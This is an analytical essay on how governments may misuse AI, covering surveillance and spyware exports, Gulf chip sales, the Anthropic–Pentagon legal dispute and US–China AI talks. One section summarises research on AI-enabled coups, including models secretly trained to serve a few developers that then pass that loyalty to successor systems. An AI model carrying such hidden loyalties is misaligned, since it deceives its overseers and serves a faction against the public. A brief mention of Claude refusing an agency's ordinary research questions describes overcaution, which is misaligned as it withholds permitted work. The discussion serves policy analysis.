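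In the earlier worked example, strong open-weight models doubled the weaker states' access, and a control aimed only at State A then prevented 2 units of expected harm, compared with 1.95 for a general control. Now suppose that State A is the source of those models, and that the targeted control also cuts the weaker states' access by a tenth. Those states account for 8 units of expected harm, so the control would prevent another 0.8, for a total of 2.8. The case for focusing on State A would then be strong again, even though much of the expected harm comes from other states.

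Critics of the focus on China can use the same facts. The people doing the harm may be in Moscow or Tehran, or belong to a criminal group with no fixed country, and a threat assessment that covers only the Chinese state's intentions would miss them. Nobody can withdraw a model once others have copied it, so controls affect only future models. The difference in refusals also matters less for open-weight models than for commercial services, because Remler himself says users can remove even strong safeguards at little cost. A North Korean hacker would find a capable open-weight model from a French or American company almost as useful as a Chinese one.

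The effect of stopping Chinese companies from publishing open-weight models depends largely on how far their best one is ahead of the best from anywhere else. If it is six months ahead, other users would be delayed by up to six months, but if there is no gap, they would download the alternative and the restriction would achieve almost nothing. Remler accepts that some of the risks come with any capable AI that lacks adequate safeguards, but he thinks the most significant ones come from China's political system. His argument is more convincing for surveillance by the Chinese state than for an Iranian hacker with a downloaded model.

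### Biological and chemical weapons

The order of countries is different again for biological weapons. In its April 2024 report on compliance with arms control agreements, the US State Department assessed that Russia and North Korea had offensive biological weapons programmes, in violation of the Biological Weapons Convention. It was less definite about China, raising concerns about research with possible military uses and saying it could not establish that China had eliminated a Cold War programme. It assessed that Iran still intended to research biological agents for offensive purposes. ODNI's 2026 judgement that China probably has biological and chemical capabilities is compatible with the State Department's assessment of China, because a country can have the ability to make such weapons without an active programme.

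The State Department found Russia, Iran, Syria and Myanmar in breach of the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2024. It did not find China in breach, but could not certify that China was complying. Syria's government has changed since then. International investigators had separately concluded that the former government's air force used chemical weapons on several occasions. North Korea has never joined the convention.

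Apart from the Syrian investigations, these are American judgements based partly on secret evidence, and they could share the biases of other American threat assessments. Egypt and Israel, both American partners, are also outside the system of chemical inspections, because Egypt has not joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and Israel has signed but not ratified it. International inspectors therefore cannot routinely check whether either country has chemical weapons, though being outside the system doesn't prove that a country has them.

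There is no public case of AI helping a state with a biological or chemical weapons programme. Russia's extensive use of chemicals in Ukraine began before today's models existed. Anthropic provided the closest recent evidence, without naming a government. *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, an Associated Press story carried by WDBO, reports that the company blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered the chikungunya virus, which causes a painful fever, in ways that could make it more dangerous. Anthropic acknowledged that such work could also lead to better vaccines and treatments, so the request doesn't show that anyone wanted a weapon.

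Anthropic's description of its own models gives a better indication of what might happen next. It says its 2025 models, such as Claude Opus 4, fell well short of being able to give a sophisticated user meaningful help with dangerous biological research. Their safeguards were meant mainly to stop novices from recreating known weapons. Anthropic says it can no longer give that assurance about its current models, and it has restricted a wider range of biological questions.

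The change matters especially for state programmes, because a government that wants biological weapons can employ trained scientists. Help that would greatly improve a novice's chances might add little to what these scientists already know, but a model that could assist experts might save them months of work. The scientists would still need laboratories, materials and practical skill. Nobody outside these programmes knows whether they use AI, and if a military laboratory ran an open-weight model on its own computers, no AI company would have a record of it.

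## Misuse by partner governments and by a developer's own

No Western government appears in AI companies' records of misuse, but those records leave out most of what governments do under contract or on their own machines. Judging America's partners and the American government therefore requires looking at what they buy and sell and what they ask technology companies to do.

### Surveillance systems and spyware

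In an early worldwide count, *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance* (2019), Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment recorded whether the governments of 176 countries used any of three technologies: "safe city" platforms that feed cameras and sensors into a control room, facial recognition, and software that helps police predict or investigate crime. At least 75 governments used one or more. Chinese companies supplied such technology to 63 countries, and American companies to 32.

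Feldstein also found AI surveillance in 51% of advanced democracies but only 37% of closed autocracies, probably in part because rich countries can afford more of it. The index shows only whether a government has the technology, so a city whose cameras operate under strict privacy law counts the same as one whose police use them to follow dissidents. Feldstein's 2022 update found AI surveillance in 97 of 179 countries, but it also counted social media monitoring, so the rise from the earlier count overstates the real growth.

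In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman assembled records of international AI deals to compare the political systems of countries buying from China and from the United States. They counted 201 Chinese export deals for facial recognition and 128 American ones. Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to buy the technology from China, especially in years of domestic unrest. They found no such pattern in American AI exports, or in China's exports of other advanced technologies.

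An earlier study by the same group suggests that the Chinese state's demand for political control helped make China strong in this export market. Chinese local governments bought more facial recognition after protests, protests then became less common, and the companies that won the contracts went on to develop more software.

This is good evidence that Chinese surveillance exports go to different buyers from American ones, which supports some concern with China in particular. It doesn't show that the exports made the buyers more repressive. Institutions in the importing countries did tend to weaken around the same time, but a government facing unrest might both buy cameras and weaken its courts. It might also have found another supplier if China had refused.

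The main suppliers of commercial spyware, which secretly takes over a phone, are not Chinese. Feldstein and Brian Kot counted 74 governments that bought spyware or tools for extracting data from phones between 2011 and 2023. Of those, 56 had bought from companies based in Israel or connected to it, and 44 were autocracies. NSO Group, the Israeli maker of Pegasus, needs a licence from Israel's defence ministry to export it, so the Israeli government shares responsibility for its sales.

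European countries have both supplied and bought spyware. Predator came from Cytrox, a company founded in North Macedonia. Researchers at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab found that someone had tried to install it on the phone of an Egyptian presidential hopeful in 2023. In Poland, the justice minister told parliament in 2024 that the security services had used Pegasus on 578 people under the previous government. Some of those cases may have been legitimate criminal investigations, but the targets included opposition politicians.

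Several American partners have already bought spyware and used it against journalists or political opponents, which suggests that some of them would use AI in the same way. Spyware mostly isn't AI, although AI makes it easier to search what spyware collects. The US government has at times treated spyware suppliers as a security problem, and put one of them, NSO, on a trade blacklist in 2021.

### Advanced chips for the Gulf

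The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have money and cheap energy but depend on American chips. During President Trump's visit to the region in May 2025, the United States and the UAE announced plans for a five-gigawatt data centre campus in Abu Dhabi. Reuters reported a preliminary agreement under which the UAE could import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. A fifth would go to G42, an Emirati company whose chairman is the country's national security adviser, and the rest to American companies operating in the UAE. In Saudi Arabia, state-owned Humain said it planned to buy several hundred thousand Nvidia chips over five years.

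The actual approvals came more slowly and covered fewer chips. In November 2025, the US Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips if they met strict security and reporting requirements. If a GB300 has about two and a half times the computing power of an H100, each company could get the equivalent of nearly 90,000 H100s. That is about two-thirds of the amount that would let a state match today's best models within a few years, according to the earlier calculation.

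American officials argued that Gulf governments would buy from Huawei if they couldn't buy from Nvidia, and that using American chips would keep the region closer to Washington. The UAE also promised to invest in American data centres and to align its security rules with American ones. G42 had already agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems as part of an earlier partnership with Microsoft.

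Critics in Congress worried mainly that China would get the chips or access to them. The publicly announced conditions address that worry but focus much less on how the Emirati or Saudi government might itself use the chips, even though Anthropic has since traced an influence campaign against UN critics to Emirati officials. A government could keep the chips away from Chinese companies and still use them to monitor its own dissidents. American companies would control most of the planned Emirati capacity, which gives Washington some leverage over misuse, but the Gulf companies G42 and Humain own the chips sold to them.

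The UAE chip deal also raised questions about the American side. In September 2025, The New York Times reported that shortly before the deal, an Emirati state-backed fund had agreed to use a digital currency from a Trump family company for a $2 billion investment. The newspaper found no evidence that anyone had explicitly offered one deal in return for the other.

### Microsoft and Israeli military intelligence

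In August 2025, The Guardian, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew site Local Call reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. According to their sources, the project followed a 2021 meeting between the unit's commander and Microsoft's chief executive. Some sources said officers had used the recordings to help choose bombing targets in Gaza, while others said the system had prevented attacks on Israelis.

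Microsoft said its chief executive had not known what kind of data the unit planned to store. An earlier company review had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. After the new report, Microsoft hired outside lawyers to investigate. On 25 September, its president, Brad Smith, announced that this review had found evidence supporting parts of the report, including that the Israeli defence ministry had used AI services and storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft cut off some cloud and AI services to one unit in the ministry, saying its terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians. It kept its other contracts with Israel, including those for cybersecurity.

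The Israeli military had said in August that Microsoft was not working with it on storing or processing data. An Israeli official later told reporters that the cut-off would not damage the military's capabilities. The Guardian's sources said the unit had quickly moved the data and planned to put it on Amazon's cloud.

Microsoft confirmed part of the journalists' account but not the claim about bombing targets, because it reviewed only its own business records and not the customer's data. That limit also explains why it learned of the surveillance so late, and from journalists rather than its own monitoring. The withdrawal shows that a supplier can enforce its terms against a close American ally, but this achieves little if the customer can move to a competitor within weeks.

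### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, is better documented because it went to court. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the undisputed facts.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. By January 2026 the terms for military customers allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but they had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic couldn't see how the military used its models and had no technical way to enforce these limits. In autumn 2025, the defence department asked the company to replace the restrictions with a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to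 drop most of them, but not the bans on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare.

Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, objected to mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons for different reasons. Under current law, he wrote, the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. AI could combine these scattered records into a picture of each person's life, for the whole population at once. His objection to fully autonomous weapons was mainly practical. They might one day prove critical to national defence, but today's models were not reliable enough.

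Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department "has no interest in using AI to conduct mass surveillance of Americans", which he called illegal, WFMD reported. He also denied that the department wanted weapons that operate without human involvement. His answer on surveillance didn't address Amodei's main point, that some of what Amodei feared is legal. But the department also had a reasonable concern. Responding to the California ruling, Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses makes it uncertain whether its product will work when commanders need it.

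The conflict escalated to an ultimatum within about a week. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called the concerns of Anthropic's leaders "understandable" but gave them until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If they refused, he would declare the company a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, since the company would be labeled a danger under the first while its product would be deemed essential under the second.

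Amodei refused. On the afternoon of the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the military to phase it out. Hegseth then forbade all military contractors from doing any business with the company. Several agencies began cutting off access that day. On 4 March, Anthropic received the formal letter declaring it a risk. That morning, the official who had written the Pentagon's risk memo emailed Amodei that "we are very close here" on the contract they were still negotiating.

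Because the government had used two laws, Anthropic had to challenge it in two courts, which reached opposite conclusions about much the same events.

| | California district court, 27 August 2026 | Washington appeals court, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, a procurement law for the military | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
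| Does the supplier need to have hostile intent? | Yes | No |
| Why the government acted, according to the court | To punish public criticism | Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Risk designation and wider ban unlawful; permanent injunction | Exclusion from Pentagon supply chain upheld, two votes to one |

In California, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, whose workings nobody can fully inspect. It argued instead that it could not trust the company. The judge found that the sanctions were unlawful retaliation for speech, though she said the department was free to choose another supplier.

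The appeals court in Washington was more willing to defer to the government on national security. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority relied on evidence that Claude had refused researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a potential operation would break its terms. The California court had given both incidents less weight. The refusals came from the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had worked to fix them. Amodei had assured the Pentagon that he had no objection to the operation. The dissenting judge in Washington thought that this law, too, required malicious intent.

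Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's critical analysis, warns that the ruling could reach far beyond AI. For example, a cloud company that threatened to suspend service over unpaid bills might also count as a supply chain risk. The court did not hold this, but the majority's reading does allow officials to use the designation power against an American company that sets conditions on its product. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* associates that power with "hostile or compromised suppliers."

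The case was still open in late November. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear it, and the administration opposed that request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported in September that the Pentagon had nearly finished moving its classified AI work off Anthropic's systems.

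Anthropic says the exclusion cost it billions of dollars in business, but it raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. A smaller company might not have been able to refuse.

Nothing in the public record shows that the Pentagon used Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or planned to. The case shows that the government wanted no contractual limits on such surveillance beyond those in law, and was prepared to punish a company that insisted on them. However, OpenAI says its own Pentagon contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance and the direction of autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If those clauses are as firm as they sound, the Pentagon can accept such limits,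 and the dispute was more about Anthropic's claim to decide them and its public criticism. If the clauses only restate existing law, OpenAI gave up the further limits that Anthropic insisted on. OpenAI's description is too short to show which is true.

### How AI could help a small group take power

The Pentagon dispute concerned what a lawful government might do with AI. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought consider the worse possibility that a few people could use AI to seize control of the state, even in an established democracy.

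They start from the fact that nobody can take or keep power alone. A would-be dictator needs soldiers to follow orders, officials to run the ministries and engineers to keep things working, and any of them may refuse, leak the plan or switch sides. Coups in mature democracies are rare partly because so many people would have to go along. If AI could do that work, the plotters would need far fewer people. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways this could become dangerous:

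- **Loyalty to a leader.** A head of government or a company could replace staff with AI systems that obey that person rather than the law.
- **Secret loyalty.** A few developers could train a model to serve them while it appears to behave normally. If that model then helped to build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on, including to military systems.
- **Exclusive access.** A small group could keep for itself AI that is much better than anyone else's at planning, hacking, persuasion or designing weapons.

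These risks can reinforce one another. For example, the leaders of an AI project might use their exclusive access to a strong model to insert a secret loyalty into the systems the army buys. The plotters could be a president and his aides, army officers, or the executives of an AI company.

The argument depends on AI that obeys the coup plotters and is far more capable and reliable than today's. It would have to replace people with physical power as well as analysts and programmers, so armies would have to give it control of a large share of their weapons. Generals are cautious about that, and have their own reasons not to make themselves dispensable. A coup also becomes harder if several companies and branches of government have AI of similar quality, because each could use its own to detect or resist the plot.

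On the other hand, the argument requires only one group with bad intentions that is in a position to act. A lead over the rest of its own state would be enough for that group, whereas decisive strategic advantage requires a lead over every other country.

The suggested defences don't depend on which country might misuse AI. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose training AI to refuse to help with a coup, letting independent auditors search for secret loyalties, and giving several institutions access to the strongest systems so that no single group has a monopoly. These proposals also make the Anthropic dispute look less one-sided. A company that can refuse a government's demands is a useful check on that government, but Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar share, in a milder form, Hegseth's objection to unelected executives having a veto over the armed forces. They would spread control more widely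 rather than give either side all of it.

### Whether American control is safer than Chinese control

Much of the case for focusing on China rests on the argument that if somebody must have the most powerful AI, it should be the United States rather than China.

The main reason is that American leaders face more people who can stop them than Chinese leaders do. Elections can remove them, courts can overrule them and journalists can expose them. The Anthropic case is an example of these checks as well as a warning. Anthropic defied the president, sued his administration and won in one of two courts. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists retired military officers, 149 former judges and employees of Anthropic's competitors as supporters. No Chinese AI company could expect to do the same, because the Communist Party controls the courts.

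China's treatment of its population supports the comparison too. In Xinjiang, the authorities combined cameras, phone searches and data analysis with the mass detention of Uyghurs and other Muslims. The UN human rights office concluded in 2022 that the detentions may amount to crimes against humanity. The United States has no present-day equivalent at home. A Chinese whistleblower who discovered a dangerous AI project would also have more trouble warning the public than an American one. However, the party's fear of losing control might lead Beijing to suppress a project quickly if it threatened the party's power.

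These protections work best for people who live in the United States, because foreigners can't vote there and have few rights in its courts. The political scientist Dov Levin counted 117 attempts by the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia to influence foreign elections between 1946 and 2000, 81 of them by the United States. Lindsey O'Rourke found that the United States made 70 attempts to change foreign governments during the Cold War, 64 of them covert. In 2026, American forces captured the Venezuelan president and attacked Iran. According to Adevărul, Al Jazeera reported that the military used Claude in the Venezuelan operation.

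China has fought no major war since its invasion of Vietnam in 1979. Someone in Caracas or Tehran could therefore reasonably fear American AI more than Chinese AI, while someone in Taipei could just as reasonably fear Chinese AI more. But the number of times a country has intervened depends on more than its intentions. The United States has had far more power to intervene than China for most of this period, and some of its targets were brutal governments. China supported armed insurgencies in South-East Asia under Mao Zedong and now puts military pressure on Taiwan and the Philippines, so it might intervene more often if it had more power.

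Courts and elections mainly affect whether a government would turn AI on its own people. Whether it would use AI against others is better judged by its past interventions. The comparison with China therefore favours the United States strongly on domestic repression, but much less clearly on the use of force abroad.

Institutions can also decay, so a system that restrains today's leaders may not restrain the next ones. Hungary entered the European Union as a democracy in 2004, and by 2020 the research institute V-Dem no longer classified it as one. Checks can fail without disappearing if they work too slowly. In the Anthropic case, agencies carried out Trump's order within hours, while the California court took six months to reach a final judgment. An earlier ruling had blocked the ban in the meantime, but the delay would matter more if AI let officials act much faster than judges can. People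 who expect a decisive AI advantage have particular reason to worry, because voters might then be unable to correct a mistake at the next election.

The usual answer is that democratic decay is a reason to prefer the country that still has democratic institutions to lose. American voters, unlike Chinese citizens, can regularly change their government. That comparison seems right, but the size of the difference also matters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of grave abuse is 40% if China gets the most powerful AI first and 15% if the United States does. A policy that shifts ten percentage points of probability from a Chinese lead to an American one then reduces the overall chance of grave abuse by 2.5 points. If American institutions weakened until the US figure reached 30%, the same policy would reduce it by only one point. Strengthening those institutions enough to bring the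 figure back to 15% would do much more, provided an American lead is the more likely outcome. With a 70% chance of that lead, it would cut the overall risk by 10.5 points.

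## What concentrating on one adversary does to policy

Critics of the focus on China say it damages policy even if China is the greatest threat. They argue that Washington overlooks dangerous conduct by useful partners, companies invoke China to win money or avoid regulation, the United States and China fail to cooperate against shared dangers, and American pressure pushes China into a race it would not otherwise have entered.

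### Pakistan's bomb and the need for allies

A government that ranks one adversary far above all others needs partners against it, and may lose their help if it objects to what they do. The best-known example is American policy towards Pakistan's nuclear programme.

In the early 1970s A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands for a subcontractor of Urenco, a European company that enriches uranium for power stations. Its centrifuges can also produce material for a bomb. Khan went home at the end of 1975 with centrifuge designs and knowledge of the suppliers, and soon ran Pakistan's enrichment project. American law barred most aid to countries that imported enrichment technology without international safeguards, and President Carter cut off aid to Pakistan under that law in April 1979.

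The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December. Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, told him that "our security policy toward Pakistan cannot be dictated by our nonproliferation policy". The Reagan administration needed to send weapons through Pakistan to the Afghan resistance. In 1981 it offered Pakistan $3.2 billion in military and economic aid over six years and the sale of 40 F-16 fighters, and Congress waived the ban.

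In 1985 Congress passed a new law allowing aid to continue only if the president certified each year that Pakistan had no nuclear explosive device and that the aid would reduce the risk of its getting one. Reagan and his successor, George H. W. Bush, kept certifying this until 1989, despite extensive intelligence about the programme. In 1987, for example, American agents arrested a Pakistani-born Canadian who was trying to buy special steel for centrifuges. Bush refused to certify in October 1990, the year after the last Soviet troops left Afghanistan.

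By then Khan's network was already exporting. It sold centrifuge designs and parts to Iran from 1987, supplied North Korea with centrifuges in the 1990s, and from 1997 sold Libya centrifuges, components and eventually documents for building a bomb. The network collapsed after October 2003, when Western governments diverted a Libya-bound ship carrying centrifuge parts.

Historians disagree about whether American pressure could have stopped Pakistan from building the bomb. Neither Carter's aid cut-off nor the sanctions after 1990 did, and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998. The political scientists Or Rabinowitz and Nicholas Miller consider American policy a partial success, because Pakistan didn't test a bomb while the aid lasted. But Pakistan broke the limit on enrichment that Reagan had asked for in 1984. The journalists Adrian Levy and Catherine Scott-Clark, in *Deception* (2007),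 argue that American officials knowingly misled Congress. There is also a dispute about how much of Khan's trade the Pakistani state approved. Khan took sole responsibility in 2004 and later withdrew that confession.

The link between American tolerance of Pakistan's nuclear programme and Khan's exports is weaker than short accounts suggest. The first Iranian deal took place while American aid was flowing, but most of the transfers to North Korea and Libya came after Washington had cut it off. Washington's concentration on the Soviet Union didn't cause Khan to sell nuclear technology, but it gave the programme a decade to mature, and he would have had much less to sell without a mature programme.

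The analogy with AI has other limits. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of these comparisons point out that AI has many civilian uses, that it is digital and hard to detect, and that private organisations do much of the research. Hatz replies that drawing a warning from nuclear history requires less similarity than copying a nuclear policy.

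In some ways, a careless partner is more dangerous with AI than with nuclear technology. Anyone with access to a model's weights can copy them in hours, and there is no shipment to intercept. But a careless partner is also less dangerous in that a copied model goes out of date, while a centrifuge plant keeps producing enriched uranium. The United States also keeps some influence over a country that needs a new generation of American chips every few years.

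The closest present-day parallel to American officials ignoring Pakistan's nuclear programme is the sale of advanced chips to the Gulf, with conditions aimed mainly at China. But no evidence has emerged that they are ignoring an Emirati AI programme as dangerous as Pakistan's nuclear one. They also don't always indulge partners, as they blacklisted the Israeli spyware maker NSO when China was already their main concern.

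### Money, regulation and the China argument

Companies have a reason to talk about China, because Congress will often fund something as national security that it would refuse to fund as a subsidy. "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done," Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer.

*When the Chips Are Down*, an April 2026 paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors, traces how technology companies have used the idea of a race. In 2018, after a scandal over the misuse of Facebook data, Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting innovations such as facial recognition would make America fall behind Chinese competitors. In 2024, a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told Californians that a state bill, SB 1047, would "let China take the lead on AI". The bill would have required developers to test powerful models for safety before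 release.

The military contractors Palantir and Scale AI made the same argument, citing China when they pressed for more Pentagon spending on AI. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and Scale won a $249 million contract in 2022.

These examples show that companies used the argument, but not that it changed the outcome. The Pentagon had its own reasons to want AI. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, but his published reasons concerned the bill's focus on the largest models. The argument also failed in 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI regulation that supporters said America needed to stay ahead of China.

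Companies also use the Chinese threat to support opposite policies. Anthropic wants tighter chip controls so that China stays behind. Nvidia, which sells the chips, has called the controls "misguided" and argues that America wins by sharing its technology with the world.

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, examines the argument against regulation on its own terms. Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls it the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the race. He says it makes sense only if three things are true:

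1. A lead gained by moving faster lasts long enough to be useful.
2. Safety rules slow developers down considerably.
3. The extra speed adds more to national security than the missing rules take away.

On the first point, Abiri cites a fall in the gap between American and Chinese models from 9% to 2% in 13 months. That figure is weak evidence because it comes from the same kind of user ratings as Stanford's later one, but China's lag of about seven months also suggests that leads are short. On the second point, his evidence is largely from other industries. Research on environmental rules has generally found small effects on competitiveness, which is encouraging but doesn't show how much a testing requirement would cost an AI company.

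Abiri's third point is the strongest. If developers skip safety tests to move faster, they may release a model that helps a terrorist or a Russian hacker, and an American lead over China would do little to prevent that. But the argument applies only to people who cite China as a reason not to regulate AI. Anthropic describes AI development as a race but also asks the government to develop its own ability to test powerful models, and chip controls are themselves a form of regulation.

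Abiri sees a similar pattern in China. Beijing's 2023 draft rules for generative AI would have required licences for all systems before release, and the final version dropped that requirement. The loosening was only partial, because officials kept political censorship, security assessments and algorithm registration.

*Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* (He and Heeks) reviews 62 academic publications and finds many critics making the same complaint about companies' motives. Its sample probably overrepresents authors who object to the phrase "AI cold war", because the review searched for works that use it. As a warning, the review also cites the 1950s, when American officials made policy around a "bomber gap" and then a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union, neither of which existed.

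Someone who profits from a warning may still be right, so none of this proves that today's threat is false. But if a company would warn about China whether or not China was dangerous, its warning is not evidence either way. Critics can have interests too; Triolo, for example, works for a consultancy that advises companies on China. The case for or against the focus has to rest on evidence that outsiders can check, such as smuggling indictments and records of hacking.

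Proposals can also be judged by whether they would reduce the danger they cite. Restricting chip sales directly limits what Chinese developers can do. Defeating a safety bill in California does not limit them, and it reduces the danger only if it speeds up American companies enough to matter.

### Cooperation against shared dangers

Rivalry can block cooperation because officials who talk to the other side risk looking weak at home, and because each government may fear that its rival will learn something useful from safety research. In early 2026 American conservatives attacked Senator Bernie Sanders for discussing international AI rules on a panel with two Chinese scientists. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that "the real threat to AI safety" was letting any other nation set the global standard.

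Rivalry weakens supporters of cooperation in China as well. Sacks told Transformer about a meeting in Shanghai in the summer of 2025, just as the White House published its AI Action Plan. A Chinese participant said the plan's opening words, about a race for "global dominance", made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety measures.

Yet the two countries share some dangers, and the clearest is misuse by people who work for neither government. In *AI risks from non-state actors*, Kyle Chan proposes common limits on what models will help with, so that a terrorist refused by an American model can't simply turn to a Chinese one. DeepSeek-R1's low refusal rate suggests that this is a real problem. Chan's essay and the three replies published with it, one American and two Chinese, came from a private dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019.

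Chan also proposes sharing information about people who try to misuse models, and setting up emergency channels. If a criminal group disguised an attack on an American power company to look like it came from China, a quick call could keep the mistake from turning into a crisis.

The replies supported the idea but doubted that it would be enough. Michael O'Hanlon of Brookings pointed out that laboratories and computers are much harder to inspect than nuclear sites. Qi Haotian argued for starting with narrow, practical steps and warned against rules that would hold back poorer countries. Zheng Lefeng thought that under a deal between two countries, attackers could still use systems from the least regulated third country, so he wanted to extend any agreement through the United Nations. He also said nuclear rules would not transfer easily to AI because they depend on scarce materials and on governments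 that can control who handles them, whereas companies sell AI cheaply to almost anyone.

According to Zheng, the first official talks on AI between the United States and China, in Geneva in May 2024, produced nothing substantive. Later that year the two presidents agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, an agreement Zheng calls largely symbolic.

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which were nearly identical except for the name of the talks. Washington called them the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using President Trump's preferred term for AI, while Beijing called them the "AI Dialogue".

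Bessent, who had been dismissive earlier in the year, became the public face of the talks. In a November speech, he said the two sides also expected to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He also said Washington had no illusions about the two countries' differences, according to UA.News' *Treasury Secretary Bessent announces US-China dialogue on AI*, which cites an Indian newspaper.

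Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI. He added that AI should not act alone in "major military actions", which may be a narrower promise. The Chinese state news agency reported only that Xi had urged both countries to keep AI under human control.

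| Chan's proposal | Position after the Shenzhen meeting |
|---|---|
| Common safety limits for models | Plans to compare testing methods; no shared limits reported |
| Sharing information on people who misuse AI | Plans to warn each other of serious incidents; nothing reported on individual users |
| Emergency channels | Agreed in September; no reported use |

These results are modest, but they count against the strongest version of the criticism. In The Cairo Review, Triolo wrote that American policy had blocked progress on an international safety regime and would continue to "preclude" it. Washington and Beijing have since opened the kind of bilateral talks he recommended, even though Bessent said after the Shenzhen meeting that the United States would keep restricting advanced chips. Rivalry evidently has not prevented talks, though it may have delayed them and probably limits what each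 side will reveal.

Nuclear history suggests why a warning channel came first. Hatz describes research on American help with nuclear safety in Russia and China. It found that sharing complex safety technology took much more trust than sharing simple technology, because each side risked exposing secrets. A warning line reveals little compared with what a joint test of an unreleased model could reveal.

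CNAS's *Promethean Rivalry* (2025) argues that the American emphasis on catastrophic risk has been "counterproductive". Many developing countries want AI for economic growth and suspect that strict safety rules would hold them back. When American officials dwell on these risks, Beijing can present itself as the more generous partner. CNAS also thinks a world that runs on Chinese AI would be more dangerous, because China has a weak safety culture. It concludes that spreading American AI may do more for safety than signing limited agreements.

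That is a reasonable warning about how talk of catastrophe sounds to developing countries, but a weaker argument against talking to China. Even if every developing country chose American AI, Chinese laboratories could still have an accident or release a dangerous model. CNAS rates the chance of cooperation on catastrophic risks as "medium-low", the highest rating among the four areas it examines, and recommends continuing diplomacy on AI safety more discreetly.

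### Whether pressure creates the race

Triolo's most serious charge is that American policy could cause the contest it is meant to win. Political scientists call this a security dilemma. One country takes steps to protect itself, a rival sees them as a threat and responds, and the response seems to confirm the first country's fears.

A simple game with invented scores shows when this happens. The United States and China each choose either to race to build the most powerful AI or to hold back. The table gives the American score for each combination, and China's scores mirror it.

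| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 4 | 0 |
| United States races | 3 | 1 |

Each country does best if both hold back and worst if it holds back alone. If p is the chance that China will hold back, restraint gives the United States an average payoff of 4p, and racing gives 3p + (1 − p), or 2p + 1. Restraint is better whenever p is above one half, so both countries would hold back if they trusted each other and race if they did not.

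Suppose American leaders believe that whoever builds it first will dominate the world, so the score for racing alone rises from 3 to 5. Racing now averages 4p + 1, which is always more than the 4p for restraint, so racing is the better choice however much they trust the other side. Belief in a decisive strategic advantage can therefore produce a race even if the belief is mistaken, which is why Triolo considers the idea so dangerous.

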